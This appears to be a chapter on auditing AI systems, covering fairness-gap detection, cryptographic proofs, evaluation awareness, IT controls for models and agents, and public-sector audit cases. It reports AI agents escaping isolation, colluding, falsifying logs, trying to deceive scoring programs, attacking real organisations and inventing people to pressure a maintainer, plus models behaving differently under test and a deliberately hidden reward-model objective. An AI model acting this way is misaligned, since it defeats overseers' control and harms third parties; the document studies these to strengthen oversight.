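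Even private data gave limited protection in their experiments, which used census records and photographs of celebrities. Without a check on plausibility, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then flagged any set of answers with more errors than the best honest model had made, and increased the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000. The gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero when the task was to recognise a smile, but in the other three settings companies could still hide some of it however many cases the researchers used. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few errors and altered answers stand out. Repayment is much harder to predict, so even honest models make many errors, and a dishonest lender's altered answers are harder to detect.

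Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the auditor's selection instead. SmartLoan first runs the app on a large set of applications, say 2,000, and commits to the answers with a cryptographic code that would reveal any later change. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers through private information retrieval, which lets someone fetch entries from a database without its owner learning which ones. If SmartLoan wanted to falsify answers, it would have to do so without knowing which ones she will read.

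If the 2,000 applications come from equal numbers of men and women, 20 altered answers would bring the overall gap down to 5 points. That is five times as many as before but still 1 per cent of the total, so fifty canaries would be no more likely to expose it. The gain comes from chance. A random 400 would now show a gap above 5 points about half the time, and SmartLoan would fail. To pass three times in four, it would have to close the gap completely with 70 altered answers, and the canaries would then catch it with a probability of about 83 per cent. (A lender with no gap at all would also fail one time in four, so 400 cases are too few for a limit of 5 points.)

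In the researchers' own calculations, using data on credit card defaults, reoffending and hate speech, the method often roughly doubled the chance of detection. In the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up 8 per cent of cases, that chance remained very small even with fifty canaries. These figures may also be too favourable, because they rest on a theorem about how many changes would be enough for a company to pass, and a clever company might manage with fewer.

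### Proof without disclosure

A lender that wants to show its honesty without revealing its model can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, apply it to a bank that has to show that its credit scores come from an approved model. The bank's software turns the model's calculation into a long series of additions and multiplications, $C$, and proves that

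$$C(x, w) = y$$

for a public input $x$, a secret $w$ (here the model's parameters) and a score $y$. Every proof also refers to a published hash of the model, so a changed parameter would show. A second code ties the proof to a set of approved applications, so that the bank can't substitute easier ones.

For a small neural network trained on German credit data, with about 7,800 parameters, a workstation took 0.74 seconds to produce a proof and 0.15 seconds to check it. An image model with 3.5 million parameters took nearly eight seconds, and large language models have billions of parameters. The proof covers a slightly rounded version of the model, with errors of up to one part in a thousand, or about 0.6 points on a score of 620. An error of that size matters only to an applicant right at the threshold.

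Scaramuzza and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap. The proof covers only the model the bank committed to, and the bank could run a different one for its customers. They suggest closing the gap with protected processor areas that can prove which model ran, or with a tamper-evident record of every answer the service gives. Even then, the proof doesn't show that the score was sensible.

### Models that recognise a test

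All these methods assume that somebody at the company is cheating. An honest company's system can also behave differently under test if its language model can distinguish an auditor's messages from a customer's. Test questions are often tidier than real ones, the stakes may be implausibly high, and the names of people and companies may sound invented.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were tests. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one real conversation picked at random, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. People scored 0.92. Models and people both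 did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

Because those models had been asked the question, the result shows that they could recognise a test, but not that they would do so without being asked. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research reported evidence on unprompted recognition. Over an experimental training run, the rate at which a model's written reasoning referred to being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The true rate of recognition could be higher, because a model may detect signs of a test without writing about them.

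The auditor's results would still hold if the company's chatbot recognised all her questions but answered them exactly as it answers customers. They become unreliable if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and there is evidence that this happens too. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from the same two organisations trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In tests, the rate of covert actions for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated, so the researchers couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

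An auditor can use a consistency check to find out whether a chatbot behaves differently under test. She gives it the same request twice, once as a customer wrote it and once with an added sign that it comes from a test, and the decision should stay the same. If the chatbot breaks a refund rule in 12 of 200 unmarked versions and 2 of 200 marked ones, her other tests have probably made it look more compliant than it is. Equal rates are harder to interpret, because the sign may have no effect or the model may have recognised the unmarked versions as tests too.

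### An objective hidden on purpose

In all of these cases, the auditor knows what behaviour she is looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could find an unwanted objective without being told what it was. They trained a model to have such an objective, drawing on the common practice of using a second model, called a reward model, to grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly.

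Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three that had its parameters and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send queries, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often connect with a concept.

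The result fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but the experiment had only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, the chance that it would be the team with only queries was one in four. The experiment also can't separate the value of the parameters from the value of the data, since the other three teams had both. The training data included documents that explicitly described the graders' supposed errors. An auditor might find nothing so explicit if a model had picked up an unwanted aim by accident.

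### Making a test look like ordinary work

Auditors already have ways to keep people from preparing for a test, and these help against both a dishonest company and a model that detects tests.

The simplest safeguard is not to announce the audit. An auditor can write to the chatbot from an ordinary customer account and compare the answers with those she gets through the connection the company set up for her. This gives her the second source that a manipulated audit lacks. This is harder with SmartLoan-App because its income checks would stop a fictitious applicant. She would need volunteers to apply in their own names, and fifty applying at once might attract attention. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that current practice requires regulators to give notice. An unannounced question can also still read like a test question, so withholding notice is better at preventing staff from manipulating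 the audit than at preventing the model from behaving differently under test.

To avoid the artificial wording of invented test cases, the auditor can replay production records, running last month's real conversations through the system again. Because customers wrote them, they contain few signs of a test. But the company usually supplies the records, and could leave out unfavorable ones unless the auditor draws the sample herself. The records also cover only situations that have already come up. With an agent, a replay may break down after a few steps because the agent acts differently this time. If it searched for an invoice last month but now emails the supplier, the log contains no reply from the supplier, so somebody has to invent one.

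An integrated test facility lets IT auditors test the live system, so they don't need a separate test. They set up a fictitious entity in the live database, such as an invented supplier at the agency, and the same software processes its payments alongside the real ones. The auditors calculate the correct results independently and compare them with the system's. At SmartLoan, the entity could be an invented branch whose applicants have matching records at the data providers. This would show whether the app that customers use is the one SmartLoan described, which a zero-knowledge proof does not show.

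Fictitious cases must stay out of the accounts, and no money must go to applicants who don't exist, so the system needs a mark that identifies these cases. Anyone who can read the mark can treat the cases differently, and so can a language model if the mark appears in its prompt. The auditor should have the mark stored where only the payment and accounting software can read it, and check that the complete prompt doesn't contain it. Even then, the facility tests how the software handles a case, not whether SmartLoan's staff use the system properly. For an agent, the company also has to intercept emails and payments after the agent sends them but before they reach anybody. If the agent can see that they don't arrive, it has another sign that the case isn't real.

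## Auditing the controls around the model, and the special case of agents

Auditing controls means examining how an organisation builds a system, changes it, grants access to it and monitors it in use, along with records of that work, such as who approved each version. An auditor can't test the model SmartLoan used last March if the lender has since deleted it, and a test she runs today may come back clean because somebody prepared for it. A record of who approved the March version avoids both problems, provided that staff made it at the time and nobody altered it later.

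### IT general controls for a learned model

General controls over access, program changes and computer operations also apply to learned models. But they have to cover more than program code, because a model's behaviour also depends on its training data, settings and, for a language model, its prompts.

| Control | Ordinary software | Learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | The agency can trace each payment to an invoice | The lender can trace its training data to the source, including every selection and correction on the way |
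| Version register | A list of released programs | A list that links each model file to its training data, settings, thresholds and prompts, with the dates of use |
| Change approval | Someone other than the programmer approves each release | The same, but also for retraining and for every edit to a system prompt |
| Access | Few people can alter the program or its tables | Few people can copy or replace the weights, the numbers the model learned |
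| Monitoring | Staff watch for failed jobs and error messages | Staff also watch for drift, because a model that has become inaccurate produces no error message |
| Human review | An official checks large payments | A loan officer decides flagged applications and can overrule the app |

Data lineage matters more in AI systems than in ordinary software because a fault in the data becomes part of the model's logic. In the 2023 chapter by Boer, de Beer and van Praat, the public body's data cover ten years in which the rules for child benefit changed repeatedly. If the body can't match each old case to the rules in force at the time, the model may learn from cases that investigators judged under rules that no longer exist. Some organisations document their data as they collect it, which is common in medicine. Others reconstruct its history only when they develop a model, and the auditor then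 has to examine the reconstruction too.

**Approval of prompt changes.** Suppose the company with the customer chatbot requires a second employee to test and approve every edit to the system prompt. The auditor asks for the approval register, the test results, and the software's automatic log of prompt edits. She starts from the log, because edits that nobody submitted for approval won't be in the register. The log contains 46 edits for the year and the register only 41. One of the five missing edits changed the cancellation deadline from 14 days to 30, and the chatbot gave customers the wrong deadline for nine days. Someone then changed it back, so testing the current chatbot would not have revealed the error.

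**Human review.** SmartLoan's staff decide the applications that the app flags. Suppose the app shows them a provisional decision, which they may overrule. The auditor asks for the decisions, the reasons for them and the times staff opened and closed each file. In 1,200 files, staff overruled the app 12 times, and they typically spent 40 seconds on a file that takes ten minutes to read. Staff are therefore probably confirming the app's suggestions without properly reviewing the files. The low rate of overruling is not enough to show this, since the app might usually be right. To test it, the auditor could add 20 files with obvious mistakes, such as an income entered twice, and count how many the staff catch.

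For drift, lenders often use the population stability index. It compares each group's share of applicants at the baseline, $e_i$, with its share now, $a_i$:

$$PSI = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

If freelancers' share of SmartLoan's applications rises from 5 to 30 per cent and salaried borrowers' share falls from 95 to 70, the index is about 0.52. Lenders commonly treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift. The auditor checks whether the alarm went off, who received it and what they did. But the index would stay at zero if a recession doubled freelancers' default rate while the shares remained the same. That change would show up only months later, in SmartLoan's repayment records.

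An auditor can examine only what the organisation recorded. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 public software projects that showed some attention to fairness, privacy, security or explainability. Developers commonly logged model performance, but not measures of fairness, privacy or explainability. A bank's private systems may be better documented. If they are not, the auditor can still calculate approval rates by group, as long as the bank kept the individual decisions and knows which group each applicant belongs to.

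### How much comfort each approach gives

The 2023 chapter compares four ways to audit an algorithm and judges how much comfort, or confidence, each gives:

| Approach | What the auditor examines | Comfort about the model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-level controls | Policies, skills, data governance and development methods across the organisation | None directly, but good controls can justify less testing elsewhere |
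| Testing the model | Design decisions, data and the model itself, for example by building a replica | Potentially high, depending on how deep the tests go |
| Monitoring controls | How the organisation watches the model in use | High if staff check individual results, much lower if they look only at totals |
| Substantive testing | A sample of individual decisions | High if the sample is large enough to represent the model's performance |

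The high ratings depend on conditions that learned models often fail to meet. Substantive testing requires a way to recognise a wrong decision, and for a loan there may be none until it is repaid or defaults. The same difficulty limits monitoring. The chapter found that controls which directly assess output quality were still rare, and that organisations more often check whether their data stay within set limits, as the stability index does. Automation can also remove an older control, because a bank that replaces twenty loan officers with one model can no longer compare the officers' results and investigate the one who stands out.

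Entity-level controls get the lowest rating, but process evidence has an advantage over every test of outputs because it can cover the periods between tests. For example, the lender retrains its model every month, so an auditor who tests only the March version learns little about the other eleven. But if the release software blocks any new version that fails a fixed set of tests, including a comparison of approval rates, she can check that the block works, that nobody bypassed it, and that all twelve versions went through it. She then has evidence about every version used that year, including those since deleted. The same reasoning underlies the PCAOB rules that let auditors rely on an earlier test of an unchanged program.

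This evidence is only as good as the tests that the block enforces. SmartLoan could document its data perfectly, have a committee approve the model and monitor it every day, and still reject too many freelancers because its old loan records underrate them. If the release tests use the same records, every new version will pass with the same fault. An auditor who checked only whether staff followed the process would find nothing to report. The chapter therefore argues that testing controls alone gives too little assurance about an algorithm, and that the auditor should also test the model or individual decisions.

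### What a certified management system covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, assesses the risks and the possible effects on people, and selects controls. An annex lists controls to consider, including records of where data came from, testing, event logs and the management of suppliers, and the organisation must justify any it leaves out. It must also audit itself, have senior management review the results, and correct what went wrong.

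ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It covers matters such as what their auditors must know about AI and how much time an audit should take. Customers can therefore be more confident that two certificates rest on comparable work.

Neither standard sets a maximum error rate for a credit-scoring model or a maximum gap in approval rates between men and women. The organisation chooses these limits itself. If SmartLoan sets its gap limit at 10 percentage points, tests the app every quarter and records the results, a gap of 7 points would not prevent certification, but an auditor whose criteria allow only 5 points would have to report a failure. Certification bodies also check only a sample of an organisation's work, usually in yearly visits, so they may never have examined the app.

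A certificate is still useful evidence about the controls. The auditor should check whether its scope includes the team that built SmartLoan-App, and whether it was valid when they built the app. If so, she could spend less time on policies and training records and more on the app's decisions.

### Internal audit at AI companies

An internal audit function could continuously examine the controls at the companies that develop the most capable models. Its auditors work for the company but report to the board, so that the managers they audit don't control what the board hears. Listed companies and banks routinely have such a function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that independent assurance at AI developers extended to the whole organisation. The developers commissioned outside tests of particular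 dangerous abilities and obtained security certificates, but the tests generally did not cover how staff used unreleased models.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits at three levels. Model-level audits examine what a model can do and whether its safeguards work. System-level audits examine access, logging, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who may approve or stop a release. They judge that model-level audits cost the most, delay releases the most and go out of date fastest. They cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so one model-level audit a year would leave at least two releases unexamined. Governance changes slowly, so an audit of it stays valid for longer. They see most value in combining the levels, because a model can be unsafe despite a sound approval procedure, and testing the model does not show whether a thief could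 copy its weights.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which many of these developers have signed, similarly requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their management of systemic risks is adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It leaves open whether an internal audit function does this work. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a company could employ a chief auditor and hire outside specialists for particular reviews. Staff auditors would then have deep access to secret material without every outside specialist seeing all of it, but they may find it harder to stay independent in a company whose founders still run it.

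### Permissions and logs for agents

A person may notice a chatbot's mistake before acting on it. An agent acts by itself, so the damage it can do depends largely on its accounts' permissions. Suppose the agency that pays its suppliers uses an agent to match invoices, email suppliers and prepare payments.

Under the principle of least privilege, each account gets only the access its task requires. The agent needs to read invoices and draft payments, but not to change a supplier's bank details or release money. The auditor compares the agent's permissions with these needs, then logs in to a test copy of the payment software with the agent's account and tries to change the bank details herself. Asking the agent to do it would be a weaker test, because a refusal would show only how the agent responded to one request, not whether the software would have stopped it.

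Separation of duties means that no one person can both start and approve a risky transaction. The agency's second approval above EUR 10,000 achieves this only if the agent can't use the approver's account. If the agency replaces the approving official with a second agent built on the same model, the second agent's judgement isn't independent of the first's, because hostile text in an invoice that misleads one may also mislead the other.

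An isolated environment keeps an agent away from systems outside its task and keeps tests from reaching real suppliers. Auditors need to test the isolation by trying to reach the internet or another agent's files from the machine where the agent runs.

Finally, the auditor needs a log of every action, with its result, the account used, and the model version and prompt in use at the time. Separate software should write the log to a place the agent can't alter. To test whether the log is complete, she selects payments from the bank's records and looks for each one in the log. She then checks log entries against the bank's records to find any for actions that never happened.

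Between April and July 2026, such controls failed or were insufficient in cybersecurity tests at three organisations that know AI agents well. The incidents show which controls an auditor should examine and which questions remain afterwards. We can't infer from them how often an invoice agent would cause harm, because the agents in these tests had tasks that called for hacking and ran with fewer safeguards than the models customers use.

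### Isolation and records in the Hugging Face incident

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal evaluation bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

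Isolation was the main control in question, but an auditor would also examine how OpenAI handled an earlier warning. On 4 July, agents' activity caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused several evaluations, replaced the affected system and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next day, agents were communicating again. The auditor would ask who approved the restart and what test had shown that the agents were separate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

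The logs were also in doubt. To check how complete they were, METR drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one, much as an auditor traces payments from the bank to the log. It estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on their main message board. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so the record showed a different action from the one they had taken. The cases METR found were small, obvious trials, but it could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

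An audit of the isolation could have shown how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they tried to. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for a way to deceive the program that scored their work. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning in 100 transcripts from the hour when most agents joined. The classification found an interest in the scoring program in 97 transcripts and a wish to help other agents in 21 (a transcript could show several motives). Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

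The agents falsified records because they believed the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. An auditor who recommends a new check on agents should therefore consider how the agents might respond if they learn about it or merely expect it.

METR's account has its own weaknesses. Three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and could read only a small part of the material, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. METR noticed that its analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and it could not rule out that the analysis agents had misled it. Relying on a model that was also used in the attack is a separation-of-duties problem, though METR could not have covered so much material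 in that time without the agents.

METR's remit did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how the behaviour arose in training. METR considers the training question part of a full investigation, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months. OpenAI's plans also go beyond conventional controls. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists changes to training alongside stronger network protection, monitoring and incident response. According to CyberScoop, the new monitoring is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes, and unresolved problems will automatically pause the work. CyberScoop also quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. A version register that listed only the model file would not capture that difference.

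### An open connection at Anthropic

The Hugging Face incident led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompt stated that the models were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the test environment had misunderstood each other.

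The relevant controls are the configuration of the environment and the oversight of a supplier. The prompt described an isolated environment, but nothing enforced the isolation. An auditor who read only the prompt would have thought the control was in place, but trying to open an outside web page from the test machine could have shown that it wasn't. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs in real time, could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

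The earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them only in late July. Ordinary sampling would have been of little help, because a random sample of 300 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 1.3 per cent chance of including any of the six. To find events this rare, an auditor needs complete logs, an automated search through all of them, and human review of whatever the search flags.

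The open connection also doesn't explain why three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then persuaded itself that everything was still a simulation. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. There were only six runs, in different scenarios, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions about the models from them.

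Anthropic sees the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' training to act as intended. That explanation fits the false statement in the prompt, but it fits less well with the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real system. When it published its account, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR. The incidents also complicate evaluation awareness, since models did real damage partly because they believed they were in a test.

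### Deliberate internet access at AISI

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge at the institute. In ten of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

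At Anthropic the internet connection was a mistake, but AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the conditions a human attacker would have. An auditor who checked only whether the set-up matched its specification would have missed the fault, because the design itself gave the agents much wider access than they needed to download tools. AISI says it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. An auditor should therefore ask when someone last reviewed an agent's permissions, and for which model.

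The second control was monitoring. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and on 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the alert came from the institute's general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked. The maintainer's refusal showed that separation of duties was working, and the invented people were an attempt to get around it. A two-approval rule gives little protection if one agent can create both approvers.

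The open access and the late alert do not explain why only some agents misused the connection. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also went beyond their task in runs where they had everything they needed. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models took none in 44 runs. AISI could not say with certainty when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

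An auditor should not treat nine in 43, or about 21 per cent, as the model's failure rate, because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts on a public website, and later agents found and used them. To measure how often a model does this by itself, the auditor would have to remove everything earlier agents left behind before each new run, including anything outside the test environment.

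## What completed audits found, and what an audit report can claim

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits the Dutch central government, examined nine government algorithms in 2022 and passed three. Its auditors worked from documents, interviews and what they observed during those interviews. The published method includes neither adversarial tests nor consistency checks, so the audit illustrates what an auditor can find without them.

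### Nine government algorithms

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on citizens or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems. Because of this selection, the six failures out of nine are not an estimate of the failure rate for government algorithms in general. Some of the nine were simple, such as one that finds the right address for a traffic fine. Others automated part of a decision, for instance on housing benefit or on whether someone was medically fit to drive.

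The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer is the Court's Dutch name), describes how the auditors reached each verdict:

1. They rated every control in the Court's framework as effective, partly effective or not effective. The framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT controls, and links ethical principles to all four.
2. They rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high risk, unless the context or some other measure reduced it.
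3. They decided whether the use of the algorithm as a whole met the framework.

At least two auditors judged each algorithm before the whole team discussed it, and each organisation could respond and send more documents.

Most of the serious findings concerned ordinary IT controls. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reported that six of the nine organisations did not know whether only authorised staff could access the algorithm and its data, or change the algorithm. The three organisations that passed used algorithms to assess fitness to drive, match fines to number plates and check benefit payments.

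The auditors could inspect most of the models and explain in outline how they worked. The exception was software that checks the quality of passport photographs, which the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced. The office did not know which variables the software used, so the Court could report a risk of discrimination but could not determine whether the software discriminated. A consistency check might have helped, because it needs only photographs and the software's decisions. An auditor could submit equally sharp and well-lit photographs of people with different skin tones and compare how often the software rejects them.

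The Court also found that organisations often did not check their algorithms for bias, and it could not rule out that some were biased. It recommended comparing outcomes between groups, but its own method did not include that comparison. It also could not say whether decisions on applications to a COVID-19 support scheme for businesses were correct, because the agency had never analysed the differences between what applicants asked for and what it granted. A pass from the Court therefore means that an organisation controls the main risks of using an algorithm, but it does not give an error rate.

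Some of the organisations disputed the findings. The responsible State Secretary asked technology and privacy officers to judge whether the six algorithms could stay in use during repairs, and their answers satisfied her. The Court called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying.

### What happened afterwards

One of the six was the police's Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which forecast where and when crime was likely. The Court had criticised the police for not checking it for bias. NL Times' *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS* reports that they kept using it until December 2025, when they concluded that its value was unclear "because there were no clear goals or measurable success criteria". The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* attributes the decision to stop to one of the police's own regular evaluations,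 so the audit may not have caused it.

A document review can uncover the reason the police gave. Under the Court's framework, auditors check whether the organisation has set a purpose for the algorithm and agreed how to measure its quality. Without a stated goal for CAS, testing thousands of its forecasts would not have settled whether the system was worth using.

In 2026 the Court applied the same framework to iTrechter, another police system. It analyses data from sensors such as number-plate cameras and alerts officers to vehicles whose behaviour fits a criminal profile. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers its use by a motorway patrol team. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police managed most of them well or partly. For example, a public prosecutor must approve each profile, and no profile may run for more than a year. But the police had not carried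 out a legally required data protection assessment, and the procedure for approving profiles did not address indirect discrimination.

The team also did not record what its alerts led to. The Court therefore could not determine how many alerts officers had followed up, or how many of those had produced a result. Nobody could tell from the records how many innocent drivers the police were stopping for each offender. An auditor could learn more by running a profile on stored camera data and having people examine a random sample of the alerts. This would also show whether some group of law-abiding drivers, such as people who commute across the border at night, fits the profile unusually often.

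The Inspectorate of Justice and Security's central finding was that OxRec, a tool that Dutch probation services use to predict reoffending, had never predicted the risk accurately (NL Times, *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026). Probation services use it about 44,000 times a year in advising judges and prosecutors. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that an official could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of OxRec, though she thought this very unlikely.

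Researchers had warned the justice ministry in 2020 that OxRec's use of postcodes could lead indirectly to ethnic profiling. The ministry considered neighbourhood and income relevant, based on the scientific evidence at the time. This is a dispute about whether offenders who differ only in neighbourhood or income should count as alike, and disputes of this kind also limit consistency checks. The accuracy of the predictions is easier to examine, because an auditor can compare the predictions for groups of offenders with their later convictions.

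### Pilots on systems under development

In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) adapted ISACA's audit framework to machine learning and tried it on two systems. They divided a system's development into stages, from specification to use, and attached questions from a European Commission checklist to each. A coloured map showed which stages the auditors had examined, and the more of the map they had covered, the more comprehensive the audit. Programmers similarly measure how much of their code their tests run.

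One audited system recommended settings for a complex safety component, and engineers chose among them and applied their choices by hand. The auditors worked with the product owner, the lead developer and the lead interface designer. Some of the data and models from development were no longer accessible. The auditors found that the interface did not show how uncertain the recommendations were, and that nobody logged which ones the engineers chose.

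The auditors recommended an experiment to test whether engineers relied too heavily on the system. The system would sometimes show its recommendations in random order instead of ranking them by performance. If the engineers usually picked whichever came first, their review would be a weak control. This is a consistency check on the engineers and the software together. The auditors also recommended adversarial testing once the system reached its beta version. They did not run the experiment or the adversarial tests themselves, so the pilot could not establish how often the system recommended unsafe settings.

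The other system was the camera software of GARMI, a robot that helps elderly people with exercises. If the software detects pain in a patient's face, the robot stops. GARMI was at such an early stage that the auditors could not yet examine its data and models, so they used a questionnaire. They could tell the developers what to document and that compliance with data protection law still had to be demonstrated. But they could not determine whether the software would recognise pain in a patient whose face is partly paralysed, because that would require testing it with such patients' faces.

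Benbouzid and colleagues conclude that some systems can't be audited because the records do not exist or the auditor is not allowed to see them. They also warn that an auditor who relies on the organisation's own specifications will miss the same problems the organisation missed. They propose letting auditors devise their own tests, but this makes audits harder to compare. The auditors and the audited organisations belonged to the same consortium, which is reasonable for a pilot but would be a problem for an independent opinion.

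Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025 came closer to testing behaviour. The AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testers, and later continued the work as a permanent "sandbox". The testers examined the applications' answers, sometimes using adversarial prompts, and many used language models to grade them. They found that suitable test data rarely existed beforehand and that people needed to check the models' grading. Such testing can reveal failures that would not appear in a policy document. However, each pair chose its own risks and measures, so the pilot produced lessons about testing but no common verdict on the 17 applications.

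### Who decides whether an audit is due

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 62 per cent of men and 55 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.89. That is above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, but the gap of 7 percentage points would exceed a limit set at 5 points. The law sets no minimum ratio, and it does not require adversarial tests or tests with pairs of matched applications.

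*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators looked for these audits at 391 employers and found 18. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, perhaps because an employer with a bad result can decide that it did not need an audit.

Enforcement has not closed this gap. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

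Seventy Dutch government organisations told the Netherlands Court of Audit that they used or had used 433 AI systems (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024). They had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of these systems, and only 5 per cent appeared in the public register. The Court concluded that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. If the duty to commission an audit depends on that classification, auditors may never see the systems that most need an audit.

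### Reasonable and limited assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much confidence its conclusion deserves. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) publishes ISAE 3000 (Revised), the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical financial information. The standard defines two levels of assurance in terms of engagement risk, which is the risk that the auditor gives a favourable conclusion when the subject has a material fault.

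| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement risk | Acceptably low | Acceptable in the circumstances, but higher |
| Work | Enough evidence to support an opinion | Less extensive, but enough for a meaningful degree of confidence |
| Typical conclusion | "In our opinion, the app met the criteria in all material respects" | "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the app did not meet the criteria" |

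In a limited assurance report, the auditor also has to summarise the work and warn readers that the level of assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. She deliberately words her conclusion as a double negative, because she is reporting that she noticed no material fault during work she had agreed to limit.

Compact's simpler rule is that audit reports should distinguish procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as substantive testing, from those that support limited assurance, such as reviews of controls or documents. Under ISAE 3000, the assurance level applies to the conclusion, not to individual procedures, and depends on all the evidence behind that conclusion.

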